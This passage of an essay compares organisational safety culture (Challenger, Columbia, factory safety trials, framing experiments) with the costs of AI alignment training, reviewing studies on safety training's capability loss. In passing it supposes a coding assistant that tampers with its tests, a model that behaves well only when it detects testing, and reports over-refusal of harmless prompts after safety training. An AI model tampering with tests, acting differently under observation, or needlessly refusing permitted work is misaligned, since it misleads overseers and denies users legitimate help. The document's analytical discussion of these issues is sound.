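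In December 1988, soon after shuttle flights resumed following the Challenger disaster, debris struck the shuttle Atlantis during launch. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. In 2003, managers declined to have Columbia's crew look for damage or to request images of the shuttle in orbit. NASA had responded more cautiously when its last disaster was recent. But Columbia carried no robotic arm, and much else had changed in 14 years, so we can't attribute the difference to the schedule alone.

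The two shuttle cases are also not fully independent. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the accidents, so it is not surprising that the same pattern appears in both.

Tight budgets and deadlines could have caused both the talk of turnaround and the neglect of the foam, so the effects of language and pressure are as hard to separate here as in an AI lab.

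In one case, though, the choice of words probably mattered in itself. NASA's rules required managers to discuss an unresolved "anomaly" at the next flight review, but not an unresolved "action". In October 2002 managers chose the milder label, "action", for the foam problem, so the documents for Columbia's review did not mention it. The Board thought a discussion might have made managers more alert when foam hit Columbia. The label had this effect through a rule, whether or not it changed anyone's attitude. This is better evidence that words can affect safety than Mulloy's remark about April, which may not have persuaded anyone.

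AI labs could make the same mistake if a release rule covers only "safety issues" and a team records an odd test result as a "quality issue". The researcher whose coding assistant tampered with its tests in six runs out of two hundred would be in a similar position to Boisjoly, with a real warning, little data and a launch date. If the release goes ahead unless someone proves harm, six runs will rarely be enough to stop it.

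### A culture is hard to install

Kroll and colleagues see many of these conditions in AI development. They write that organisations often see safety and risk assessment as adding cost and delaying projects, and that when a project falls behind, people cut safety margins to make up the time. They argue by analogy, without measurements from inside AI labs, so their argument can suggest which conditions to look for but can't show how common those conditions are.

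They also warn against relying on culture change as the remedy. Citing the sociologist Susan Silbey, they write that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior person to object, but the objection changes the outcome only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss. The Challenger case supports this. Boisjoly objected repeatedly and at length, and Hardy testified that nobody had stopped anyone from speaking.

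Kroll and colleagues prefer to settle the default before a deadline arrives. Their example is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large internet services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", which limits how much a service may fail, and new features wait if the service exceeds it. Senior managers can often override the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. An engineer who wants to delay a launch therefore doesn't have to argue the whole case from scratch. This works partly because downtime is easy to measure. An AI lab would find it much harder to set such a limit for a model that might behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

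## Can changing the way managers talk about safety change behaviour?

Surveys and accident reports can't separate the effect of what managers say from the effect of the pressures around them. A better test is to change how some managers talk, leave the others alone, and compare their teams. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) reports such a trial in a factory that made steel and aluminium sections for large metal structures.

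### A trial in 26 work teams

The factory's 364 production workers belonged to 26 teams, each with its own supervisor. The researchers chose 13 supervisors at random to receive feedback on how they talked to their teams. The other 13 got none until after the trial. One supervisor in the feedback group refused to take part because he was about to retire, so his team swapped places with a randomly chosen team from the other group.

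Students phoned workers at random times of the working day and asked about their last conversation with their supervisor. Workers rated how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor, from 1 (low or none) to 3 (high). Zohar's conference slides about the trial, *Supervisory Messages as Leverage for Safety Climate Improvement* (2014), give "Take a break if you're tired" as an example of a safety message and "This job must be completed on time" as an example of a speed message.

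Each supervisor in the feedback group had two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. A graduate student showed the supervisor a bar chart of the team's ratings beside the average for other supervisors in the group. The supervisor then chose a target for each bar. The student had only about an hour's training and gave no advice on what targets to set.

Workers also filled in a questionnaire six to eight weeks before and after the programme. Two outside safety consultants inspected every team's work for risks such as fire, electrical faults and poor handling of materials. They didn't know which supervisors had received feedback.

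| Average score | Feedback teams, before and after | Other teams, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety messages workers heard (1 to 3) | 1.84, 2.78 | 1.68, 1.89 |
| Speed messages workers heard (1 to 3) | 2.27, 1.41 | 2.38, 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32, 3.93 | 3.19, 3.29 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75, 2.37 | 2.73, 2.64 |
| Safe behaviour, self-reported (1 to 5) | 2.81, 3.20 | 2.75, 2.93 |
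| Consultants' safety score (1 to 10) | 6.01, 7.79 | 6.23, 6.09 |

The second round of phone calls came before the second feedback session, so a single session was enough to change what workers heard.

The consultants' scores are the strongest result, because they don't depend on what workers reported about themselves. The behaviour result is weaker, because workers in the other teams also reported behaving more safely. Zohar and Polachek think the phone calls and general talk about the project probably caused that improvement.

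### What changed in the conversations

Zohar and Polachek wanted supervisors to make safety part of planning a job by bringing up the safety rule that matters most for it. They hoped this would replace conversations in which a supervisor goes through the production schedule and then separately reminds everyone to keep working safely.

A manager in an AI lab could do the same. When planning the last week of work on a coding assistant, the manager could ask how the team will find out whether the assistant tampers with a program's tests, instead of going through the release schedule and ending with a reminder that safety matters.

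The researchers describe the feedback as showing supervisors how far they had combined safety with production in this way. But the phone survey had separate questions about safety and speed, and none about whether the supervisor had connected them. The scores are consistent with Zohar and Polachek's prediction that speed would seem less important once supervisors discussed the two together, but they are equally consistent with supervisors talking more about safety and dropping the subject of speed.

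### Was it the words?

The fall in messages about speed makes the trial harder to interpret. Workers in the feedback teams also reported a lighter workload, so their supervisors may really have stopped pushing them so hard. If so, the slower pace could explain much of the improvement, because it gave the teams more time to work safely. To isolate the effect of safety talk, the trial would have needed another group whose supervisors talked more about safety but kept up the pressure for output.

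They didn't measure output either, so the trial doesn't show whether supervisors improved safety by giving up some production. If the safer teams produced just as much, the trial would be good evidence that safety in this factory did little to reduce output.

Senior management had also endorsed the project. The head of manufacturing called all the supervisors to a meeting, where they heard that the project aimed to close the gap between the company's safety policy and practice on the shop floor. Both groups attended, so the endorsement alone can't explain why only one of them improved so much. But the same feedback might achieve little at a company where supervisors suspect their bosses care only about output.

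We also don't know how long the effect lasted, because the company changed owners and the researchers had to cancel a follow-up planned for a year later. The trial covered only one factory. The paper contains at least one clear error, an average of 0.77 for teamwork messages on a scale that starts at 1. This error doesn't directly affect the safety results, but it is a reason to want a second trial before relying on the exact figures.

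Zohar's own explanation gives language a fairly modest role. As in the earlier account with Luria, a supervisor's words matter as evidence of what managers will reward. One heading in the 2014 slides reads "It's the reward system, stupid", and the slides call safety an "add-on" that takes unproductive effort and money. Zohar, who produced the best evidence that talk matters, thus also describes safety as a cost and sees no contradiction in doing so.

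### Other attempts to improve safety climate

An earlier experiment, *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they dealt with safety when talking to their workers. These exchanges became more frequent, minor injuries fell, and earplug use and safety climate improved, while a control group's exchanges stayed the same. Injuries and earplug use are better evidence than opinions. But the supervisors' own managers also saw the feedback and made the priority of safety an explicit performance goal, so the improvements may be partly due to this new incentive rather than the talk itself.

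Zohar has also used the method to improve the safety of people other than the workers themselves, which is closer to the situation in AI. *Measuring and Improving Safety Climate in Different Industries* (Zohar, 2016) describes a project with 445 nurses on 28 hospital wards, where the messages were about patients. The slides report that patient safety climate improved but give no statistical test, so this is weak evidence.

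A larger programme in Dutch health care had a much smaller effect. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, analysed answers from 520 employees at five organisations. Over six months, senior managers met staff to discuss their health and safety, supervisors took three half-day courses in safety leadership, and teams discussed safety online and then in person. On a five-point scale, safety climate rose from 3.41 to 3.46 in the teams that took part and fell from 3.36 to 3.28 in the others.

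The difference between those changes is 0.13 points, compared with 0.51 in the metal factory, though the questionnaires differed. More than half of the 0.13 comes from the decline in the control group. Bronkhorst and colleagues suggest that a survey with no action afterwards may have led those employees to think safety was just paperwork. Only 39% of the employees they invited completed both surveys, and one of the five organisations chose its teams by asking which supervisors were interested rather than at random.

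The course for supervisors, which included communication practice, didn't noticeably change how staff rated their supervisors' commitment to safety. Ratings fell slightly in both groups. The researchers note that they ran the survey only two months after the last session, which may have been too soon. General training in how to talk about safety may also be less effective than showing a supervisor what the team heard last week, but nobody has compared the two directly.

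Voluntary behaviour, such as putting in extra effort to improve safety, increased relative to the control group, but compliance with rules did not. This resembles the pattern Christian and colleagues found in their pooled studies. Employees gained most if they said that the programme had changed actual procedures and that their supervisor had supported it. That comparison isn't randomised, so people who already felt good about safety may have judged the programme more kindly.

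### When an ethical choice looks like a business one

These trials changed how much managers talked about safety. The worry about the cost framing is slightly different, that the way a choice is described can change what kind of decision people think they are making. Psychologists call this way of seeing a choice a decision frame.

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, studied situations in which people could cooperate for everyone's benefit or look after themselves. People cooperated less when there were weak checks and penalties for not cooperating than when there were no penalties at all. The penalties seemed to make them see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one. Someone making a business decision compares the penalty with the gain instead of asking what is right, so a weak penalty doesn't deter them.

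The psychologist Ann Tenbrunsel has connected this research to the Challenger launch, which Thiokol's executives treated as a "management decision". According to her figures, quoted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011), more than 94% of people who saw a decision as an ethical matter behaved ethically, compared with about 44% of those who saw it as a business matter.

That gap looks enormous, but the frame may not have caused it. Researchers had generally asked people which kind of decision they thought they were making, rather than assigning them a frame. People who care more about ethics are probably also more likely to call a decision ethical.

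Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021), in *It's Just Business*, therefore assigned the frames at random. In their first experiment, 219 people online watched an advertisement about productivity at work, one about a woman using technology to help children communicate, or a neutral one or none. Each participant then divided an imaginary $87 with another person, who knew only that the sum was between $5 and $90. Participants could lie about how much there was.

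People who had seen the business advertisement understated the sum by $15.25 on average, compared with $5.76 for those who had seen the ethical one and $16.09 for those who had seen no advertisement. So the two advertisements had different results because the ethical one made people more honest, not because the business one made them less so.

If the same holds in AI labs, dropping the word "tax" would achieve little by itself. Staff may already treat a release as a business decision when managers don't frame safety in any particular way, and managers would have to give them a reason to see it as more than that.

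Another experiment comes closer to the cost framing. Rees and colleagues had 137 people write about how to make either a business decision or an ethical one, then asked some of them to weigh the personal costs and benefits before dividing a sum of money.

| Average understatement of the $87 | No cost–benefit prompt | Cost–benefit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Business frame | $21.89 | $16.29 |
| Ethical frame | $5.45 | $22.88 |

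Thinking about costs and benefits removed the advantage of the ethical frame. It made no significant difference to people in the business frame, who were presumably weighing costs already. In a separate experiment, people in the business frame lied less when asked to consider the effect on the other person as well as on themselves.

These results are only suggestive. The money was imaginary, and several of the main findings were barely statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the basic comparison with 202 students, using pictures of money and of the Ten Commandments instead of advertisements, the difference between the frames was not statistically significant. The researchers also prompted people to consider costs and benefits to themselves, which is more selfish than weighing a week's delay against harm to customers, as a manager might.

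### When parents treated a fine as a price

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Some parents arrived late, and a teacher had to stay behind with the children. After four weeks, six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

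| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centres removed it. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't distinguish between them with their data.

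One explanation is that social norms changed. Parents had seen the teacher who waited as doing them a favour, and tried not to abuse it. Once lateness had a price, they saw the waiting as a service they could buy as often as they liked, and they kept seeing it that way even when the price dropped to zero.

The other explanation is that parents learned something from the fine, without any change in their morals. Their contract didn't specify what would happen to people who were often late, so they might have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. When the centres introduced the fine, parents learned that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Lateness rose gradually over the first few weeks, which fits this explanation well, since parents seem to have been testing how much lateness the centres would tolerate.

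*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports a similar result from another experiment with ten centres. This makes the original finding less likely to be a fluke, although the same two researchers ran both studies. The second study also tracked individual families, and lateness rose most among those who were already often late.

When other researchers turned the day-care case into an online survey, respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and would go back to their old habits once it ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but these suggest that fines don't always backfire as they did in Haifa.

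A French town also got the opposite result with real parents. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at the 32 children's centres in Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced a fine. Parents had helped design the scheme. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. When officials explained the scheme, they talked about the burden on staff, not the money.

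Deschamps and Pénin think all of these features helped. The town introduced them together, so nobody can tell how much the explanation contributed. The threat of exclusion alone might account for the difference, because people could no longer assume that a small fine was the worst that could happen.

### Could the word "tax" work the same way?

A researcher might run an extra test because releasing a poorly tested model seems wrong. After often hearing safety described as an "alignment tax", the same researcher might start asking whether the test is worth the week it takes. This is an inference from experiments on other topics, none of which used the word "tax" or took place in an AI lab.

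The day-care study supports the inference less than it first seems to, because the fine and the alignment tax apply to opposite choices. Parents paid the fine for being late, so they could feel entitled to be late. The alignment tax is what a team gives up by doing alignment work, so a team that skips the work doesn't bear the tax and doesn't come to feel entitled in the same way. A closer parallel to the fine would be a rule that let a team release a model without finishing its safety tests if it gave up part of its budget.

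The centres' notice also called the charge a "fine", which implies disapproval, but parents still treated it as a price. The charge itself, and what parents learned from it about the consequences, seem to have mattered more than the label. "Alignment tax" is only a label, with no charge attached. Staff don't learn from it what will happen if they skip a test, though they might guess that management would be glad to save the money.

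The cost–benefit experiment is a better match, because it changed only what people thought about before they chose. If its result holds in AI labs, describing safety as a tax would have little effect on staff who already see a release as a business decision, and would do the most damage among those who see safety as a moral obligation. That would be bad for a lab, because these are probably the people most willing to report a problem nobody has asked about.

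It also suggests a fairly easy precaution. People in the business frame became more honest when they had to think about the person on the other side. A manager who tells a team that a week of testing will cost sales could also say who might get hurt without it. The team could then weigh the lost sales against the possible harm. The weight a cost deserves depends on its size, and many people who talk about an alignment tax have no figure in mind.

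## How much capability does alignment work cost?

If alignment work makes models less capable, calling it a cost is accurate, and the size of that cost is what matters. Results from recent experiments vary widely. In one, safety training cut a model's average reasoning score by about two thirds. In another, the same model became about as safe as in the first experiment but reasoned slightly better than before.

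### Measuring the loss

The performance tax described earlier can be written as the change in a model's score on one test:

change in capability = score after safety training − score before safety training

In this section, a negative result means that safety training reduced capability, a loss known as an alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the tax as a positive number and records every gain as zero, so its formula can never show that safety training improved capability.

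In a hypothetical example, a company trains its model to refuse harmful requests, and the share it helps with falls from 40% to 5%. The model's score on a science test falls from 70% to 67%, while its score on a coding test rises from 60% to 61%. The average change across the two tests is −1 point, which hides most of the 3-point loss in science.

Suppose another training method lowers the science score by only one point but leaves harmful answers at 25%. The company loses less capability but also gains less safety. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, therefore proposes setting a safety target and measuring what it takes to reach it. The measure could be the number of failures testers find, the training effort needed to fix them, or the capability lost. Most of the experiments below don't hold safety fixed, so a capability loss means little without the safety result.

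Small differences in scores may also be noise. On a test with 30 questions, one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that small gaps between scores are hard to interpret. It cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results.

### Why safety training can lower scores

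A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that it uses for every task. Training it to refuse harmful requests changes some of the same numbers that help it do mathematics.

Full retraining on refusals may change far more of a model's weights than it needs to. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, examined a 14-billion-weight model trained this way. In most layers, the changes were spread over roughly 40 to 100 independent directions. Earlier research had suggested that only one or a few directions control refusal, so the other changes probably did little for safety, and some may have damaged reasoning.

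Xue and Mirzasoleiman froze the original weights and trained a small add-on that could change each layer in only a few directions. With just one direction, models of three sizes, from 7 to 14 billion weights, became about as safe as they did with full retraining and kept nearly all of their reasoning ability. The method worked less well on a model trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Their explanation is that reasoning draws on many directions at once, so it can tolerate a small disturbance better than a simpler skill can.

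The training answers can also harm capability. Developers often train a model on refusals written by another model, and it learns that model's way of thinking as well as the refusals. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the training answers in its own words before it was trained on them. With 600 training examples, reasoning accuracy was 29.0% when none of the answers were rewritten and 66.4% when all of them were.

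### A 31-point loss in a reasoning model

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how safety training affects reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Their main model was s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, which they trained on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One set of refusals had the same short thought every time, "I should not answer this question!" The other set, SafeChain, contained long reasoning about why each request was harmful.

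| Stage of training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After safety training with reasoned refusals | 56.3 | 30.8% |

The reasoning score averages two mathematics tests and a test of graduate-level science. By the formula above, the short refusals lowered it by 30.9 points and the reasoned ones by 7.1. The short refusals made the model almost completely safe on the safety test, but left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. With the reasoned refusals, the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the requests.

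Huang and colleagues repeated the science test with two other models built from the same starting model. The short refusals lowered each model's score by about 15 points. With the reasoned refusals, one model lost 8.1 points without becoming safer, as its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The other, made by DeepSeek, lost only 1.0 point. A larger DeepSeek model had written those refusals, so they were probably closer to how the smaller one already reasoned, which fits Xie and colleagues' explanation.

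These losses come from a deliberately simple procedure. The safety training included no mathematics or science problems, which might have preserved those skills. Huang and colleagues also used only supervised training, in which a model copies example answers. They caution that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own, might have different effects. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training by reinforcement learning often makes models forget general abilities too. Its method reduces this forgetting by steering each change to the model away from the directions those abilities depend on.

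### How far newer methods reduce the loss

Three projects published in 2026 show how much the loss of capability depends on the method. Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite its training answers, and Sun and colleagues adjusted reinforcement learning so that safety and reasoning interfere less. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues intervened much earlier in training, adding documents about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations to the text from which a model first learns language.

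In this table, higher scores are better. The papers used different tests, so scores from one can't be compared with scores from another.

| Model and method | Capability, without and with safety work | Safety, without and with safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion weights, original short refusals | 57.8, 18.5 | 38.3, 99.5 |
| Same model, rewritten refusals | 57.8, 48.7 | 38.3, 96.3 |
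| Same model, rewritten refusals and small updates | 57.8, 59.2 | 38.3, 98.7 |
| Xie and colleagues, 32 billion weights, original short refusals | 68.4, 47.0 | 27.6, 97.0 |
| Same model, rewritten refusals | 68.4, 60.1 | 27.6, 93.9 |
| Sun and colleagues, 7 billion weights | 65.5, 64.8 | 44.0, 92.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, 14 billion weights | 73.4, 73.8 | 60.8, 94.3 |
| Tice and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | 49, 45 | 66, 91 |

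Xie and colleagues advertise a 30.2-point improvement over ordinary safety training for the smaller model (48.7 against 18.5). The higher score is still 9.1 points below the model's score before any safety training.

The loss disappeared when they combined rewritten answers with small updates like those Xue and Mirzasoleiman used. This is the most encouraging result in the table, but it is slightly odd, because small updates with the original refusals left the average safety score at exactly 38.3, although Xue and Mirzasoleiman had made similar models safe with nearly the same method. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

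Sun and colleagues train on harmful requests and reasoning problems together. At each step they calculate one change to the weights that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety change. Writing s for the safety change and r for the reasoning change, the corrected safety change is

s − [min(0, s·r) / |r|²] r

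where s·r is negative when the two changes pull against each other. Imagine a model with only two weights. Reasoning would improve if the first went up, so r = (1, 0). Safety would improve if the first went down a little and the second went up, so s = (−1, 2). The corrected change is (0, 2), which keeps the part that helps safety without hurting reasoning.

The mathematics guarantees no loss only for very small steps, and with realistic ones some loss can build up. The averages also hide some of it. The 7-billion model's average fell by only 0.7 points, but its score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The largest model, with 671 billion weights, lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge, while its score for safe reasoning rose from 38.0 to 73.0. (For the 14-billion model, the paper prints a starting safety average of 65.8, but the individual scores average 60.8, the figure in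 the table.)

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the added documents made up about 1% of the training text. After both models went through the same later training, the model trained without the documents chose the misaligned option in 34% of test scenarios, and the model trained with them did so in 9%. The model trained with the documents scored an average of 4 points lower across seven capability tests, but 11 points lower on two of them. Adding the documents only near the end of the first stage of training reduced the average loss to 2 points. The researchers trained only one model of each kind because training from scratch is expensive, so part of these differences may be due to chance.

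Apart from the 671-billion model, these are small open models, and the results may not carry over to leading companies' much larger models. Canale ran a pilot on open models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. The computing power needed to correct the risky attitudes they expressed grew roughly as model size to the power 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. Larger models also come with larger budgets, which may make that increase easier to cover. Correcting false answers took about the same amount of computing power at every size. However, the amount needed to correct risky attitudes grew faster among the larger models in the pilot, and Canale makes no claim about the leading models.

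### When capability training weakens safety

Before any safety training, reasoning training had already raised the rate of harmful answers in Huang and colleagues' main model from 16.7% to 60.4%.

Reasoning can make a model less safe even without retraining. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model that lets users switch its reasoning on or off. Switching it on raised the rate of unsafe answers at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the worst case, although the increase for the largest model was small enough to be chance. The weights were the same in both conditions, so safety training can't explain the difference.

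The size of a "safety tax" therefore depends on where the measurement starts. Huang and colleagues start after reasoning training, when the model is at its most capable and least safe, so they attribute any later loss of reasoning to safety training. Compared with its scores before reasoning training, the model trained on reasoned refusals gained about 16 points in reasoning and gave harmful answers nearly twice as often, so it would be just as fair to call reasoning training a tax on safety. Whichever team works on a model last is likely to be blamed for the trade-off. If that is usually the safety team, the word "tax" will make its work seem to reduce capability more than it does.

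Latif and colleagues also tried to repair VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. One method reduced unsafe output from 15.4% to 9.9% and lowered the mathematics score from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one question in 200. Another lowered the mathematics score by 5 points but only reduced unsafe output to 15.2%. The two runs used different amounts of training data, so they don't establish which method is better. They do show that a model can lose a lot of capability without becoming much safer.

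### Costs that test scores miss

Mathematics tests contain no questions that sound dangerous, so a model that refuses far too many harmless requests can still get full marks. Sun and colleagues tested for this with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Their 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards, and the safety scores in the paper's main comparison match those of this version. When they added harmless examples to the training, needless refusals fell to 22.3%, while average safety on two tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. Xie and colleagues' model answered every harmless prompt of this kind before ordinary training on short refusals, but only half afterwards.

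Safety work can also make answers slower. Sun and colleagues teach their model to assess whether a request is safe before responding, even when the request is harmless. The model has to generate more text, so the user waits longer and the company pays for more computing power. A benchmark that only marks the final answer right or wrong doesn't measure the delay or the added expense.

The computing power used for safety training varies widely. Huang and colleagues needed about ten minutes on eight graphics processors to train on the short refusals, and fifteen for the reasoned ones. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 chips to train their largest model. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 processor-hours to train each model, but the extra documents were only about 1% of the text, so they account for roughly 200 of those hours. Generating the documents took additional computing power.

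Staff time is harder to measure. Tice and colleagues count implementation difficulty as part of the safety tax, because developers are less likely to adopt a method that needs new algorithms. Their own method is relatively easy to implement, since a developer mostly has to add documents to text it already uses.

The formula doesn't count delay. The extra week of investigation in the coding assistant example doesn't change the model, so its tax is zero on every benchmark, even though that week might be the most expensive part of the safety work for the company.

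### Which costs come with safety itself?

The loss of reasoning ability seems to depend mostly on the training method. Xie and colleagues used the same model and the same set of harmful requests throughout, and reached similar levels of safety each time. Depending on the method, reasoning scores fell by 39 points, fell by 9 or rose by 1. Since changing the method removed the loss, safety itself doesn't seem to require it. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares safety and usefulness across models, also finds that the alignment training method affects the balance between the two more than model size does.

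Some of the loss may be harder to remove. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) proposes a theory in which a safety behaviour and a skill are each a direction inside the model, and the tax rate is the square of the cosine of the angle between them. The rate is 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0 at right angles, where a developer can improve safety without affecting the skill.

Young expects part of this overlap to come from crowding. A small model has to fit many skills into a limited space, so some end up close to the safety direction by accident, and this part should shrink as models get larger. The rest comes from the tasks themselves and would remain. Young suggests separating the two by measuring the loss in each skill across a range of model sizes. If the loss keeps shrinking towards zero, it came from crowding, but if it levels off above zero, the skill and the safety behaviour really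 do overlap. Mathematics and coding might be such skills, since Young notes that Niu and colleagues' method lowered scores by less than 1% on most tests but did worse on those two.

This is theory rather than measurement. The name "tax rate" is also slightly misleading, because squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the rate is the same whether improving safety harms the skill or helps it. Young's equations allow capability and safety to improve together, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean a loss of capability.

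Other losses of capability are more clearly part of safety. Training a model not to explain how to make a poison is meant to make it less useful to someone who wants to make one. Some needless refusals are also unavoidable, because as long as a model can't reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones, making it stricter will turn away more innocent users. Better training can improve its judgement, as Sun and colleagues' harmless examples seem to have done, but their model also became slightly less safe.

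Testing also takes time and people, whatever the training method. Better tools may shorten the work, but they can't eliminate it. If a manager says that investigating a strange test result will take a week, that may well be right, and a better training algorithm won't make the investigation faster. The 31-point loss reported by Huang and colleagues, however, is the result of one simple training recipe, so a manager who cites it as the effect of safety work in general is overgeneralizing.

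## When does alignment work make AI models more useful?

The best-known case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3 in 2022. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog, GPT-3 produced three more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 could already write French, so the additional training seems mostly to have made an existing skill easier to use.

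### Training on human preferences

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each request, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
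3. The first model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion weights, to answers from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given worked examples to help it follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time.

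The training also lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, an effect Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. Mixing in more of GPT-3's original training text reversed most of the drop without making the contractors like the answers less, although InstructGPT still lagged on translation and two reading tests. The final training run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The researchers concluded that further alignment work was more cost-effective than a bigger model for their customers' tasks.

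A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the effect depends on model size. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion weights, and collected two sets of preferences. For one, people asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. For the other, they tried to provoke the model and marked which answer was more harmful.

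The smaller models got worse on a wide range of tests, which Bai and colleagues called a severe tax. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion weights, improved when tested without worked examples and did about as well as before with them. If a few examples give the model without this training the same score, the training probably hasn't added much new ability. But most users don't write worked examples, so the training still makes the model more useful to them.

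The small models may also have been at a disadvantage because Bai and colleagues collected the preferences from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, whose answers looked very different from a small model's. The size at which the tax disappears may therefore depend partly on the data.

The leading AI companies all adopted some form of preference training. Later they added much more reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing code that passes tests. This made models far better at reasoning but also created new ways for safety training to go wrong, including the large losses described in the last section. Gains and losses now often appear in the same model. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a developer's published account of a model's tests), Anthropic reports that the model invents facts and flatters users much less than its predecessor.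 On computer security coding tasks, it refuses malicious requests more reliably, but it also refuses harmless ones more often.

### The argument for a negative tax

Cameron Berg and colleagues at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued in 2024 that alignment researchers should look for methods with a negative tax, meaning methods that make a model more capable as well as safer. Companies are investing enormous sums in more capable AI and are unlikely to stop. They have no reason to avoid a safety method that leaves capability unchanged, but no commercial reason to adopt it either. If the method makes the model more capable, even a company that cares only about profit has to use it to keep up with competitors.

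Their main example is RLHF. They note that GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than the raw model it was built from, and that companies adopted the method because they needed it to compete. They also cite OpenAI's o1, which did about four times better than an earlier model on a difficult test of resistance to harmful requests. They credit this to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. This example is weak because, as a reader pointed out, OpenAI didn't say in its public documents whether it had trained o1 that way.

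Berg and colleagues are most interested in more speculative methods. They would like to build AI systems that take others' interests into account when making decisions, perhaps by borrowing from how human empathy works. Such a system might cooperate better and be less likely to do harm, but the researchers present no measurements of this.

They concede that some trade-offs would remain. A developer might still have to choose between slightly more performance and slightly more safety, but a better method could make both options better than anything available before. This seems right, and it fits the experiments in the last section, where changing the training method removed most of the performance loss. So even when one method has a negative tax, further safety work could still reduce performance.

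Another reader objected that "negative tax" stretches the definition, because a company could keep the part of a method that makes the model more helpful and drop the part that makes it refuse. The full method would still make the model less useful than that version. In reply, Berg and colleagues distinguished methods that happen to have two uses from methods in which the safety property itself improves performance. Faults that are bad for both safety and customers are the best place to look for the second kind.

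### When a safety fault is also a product fault

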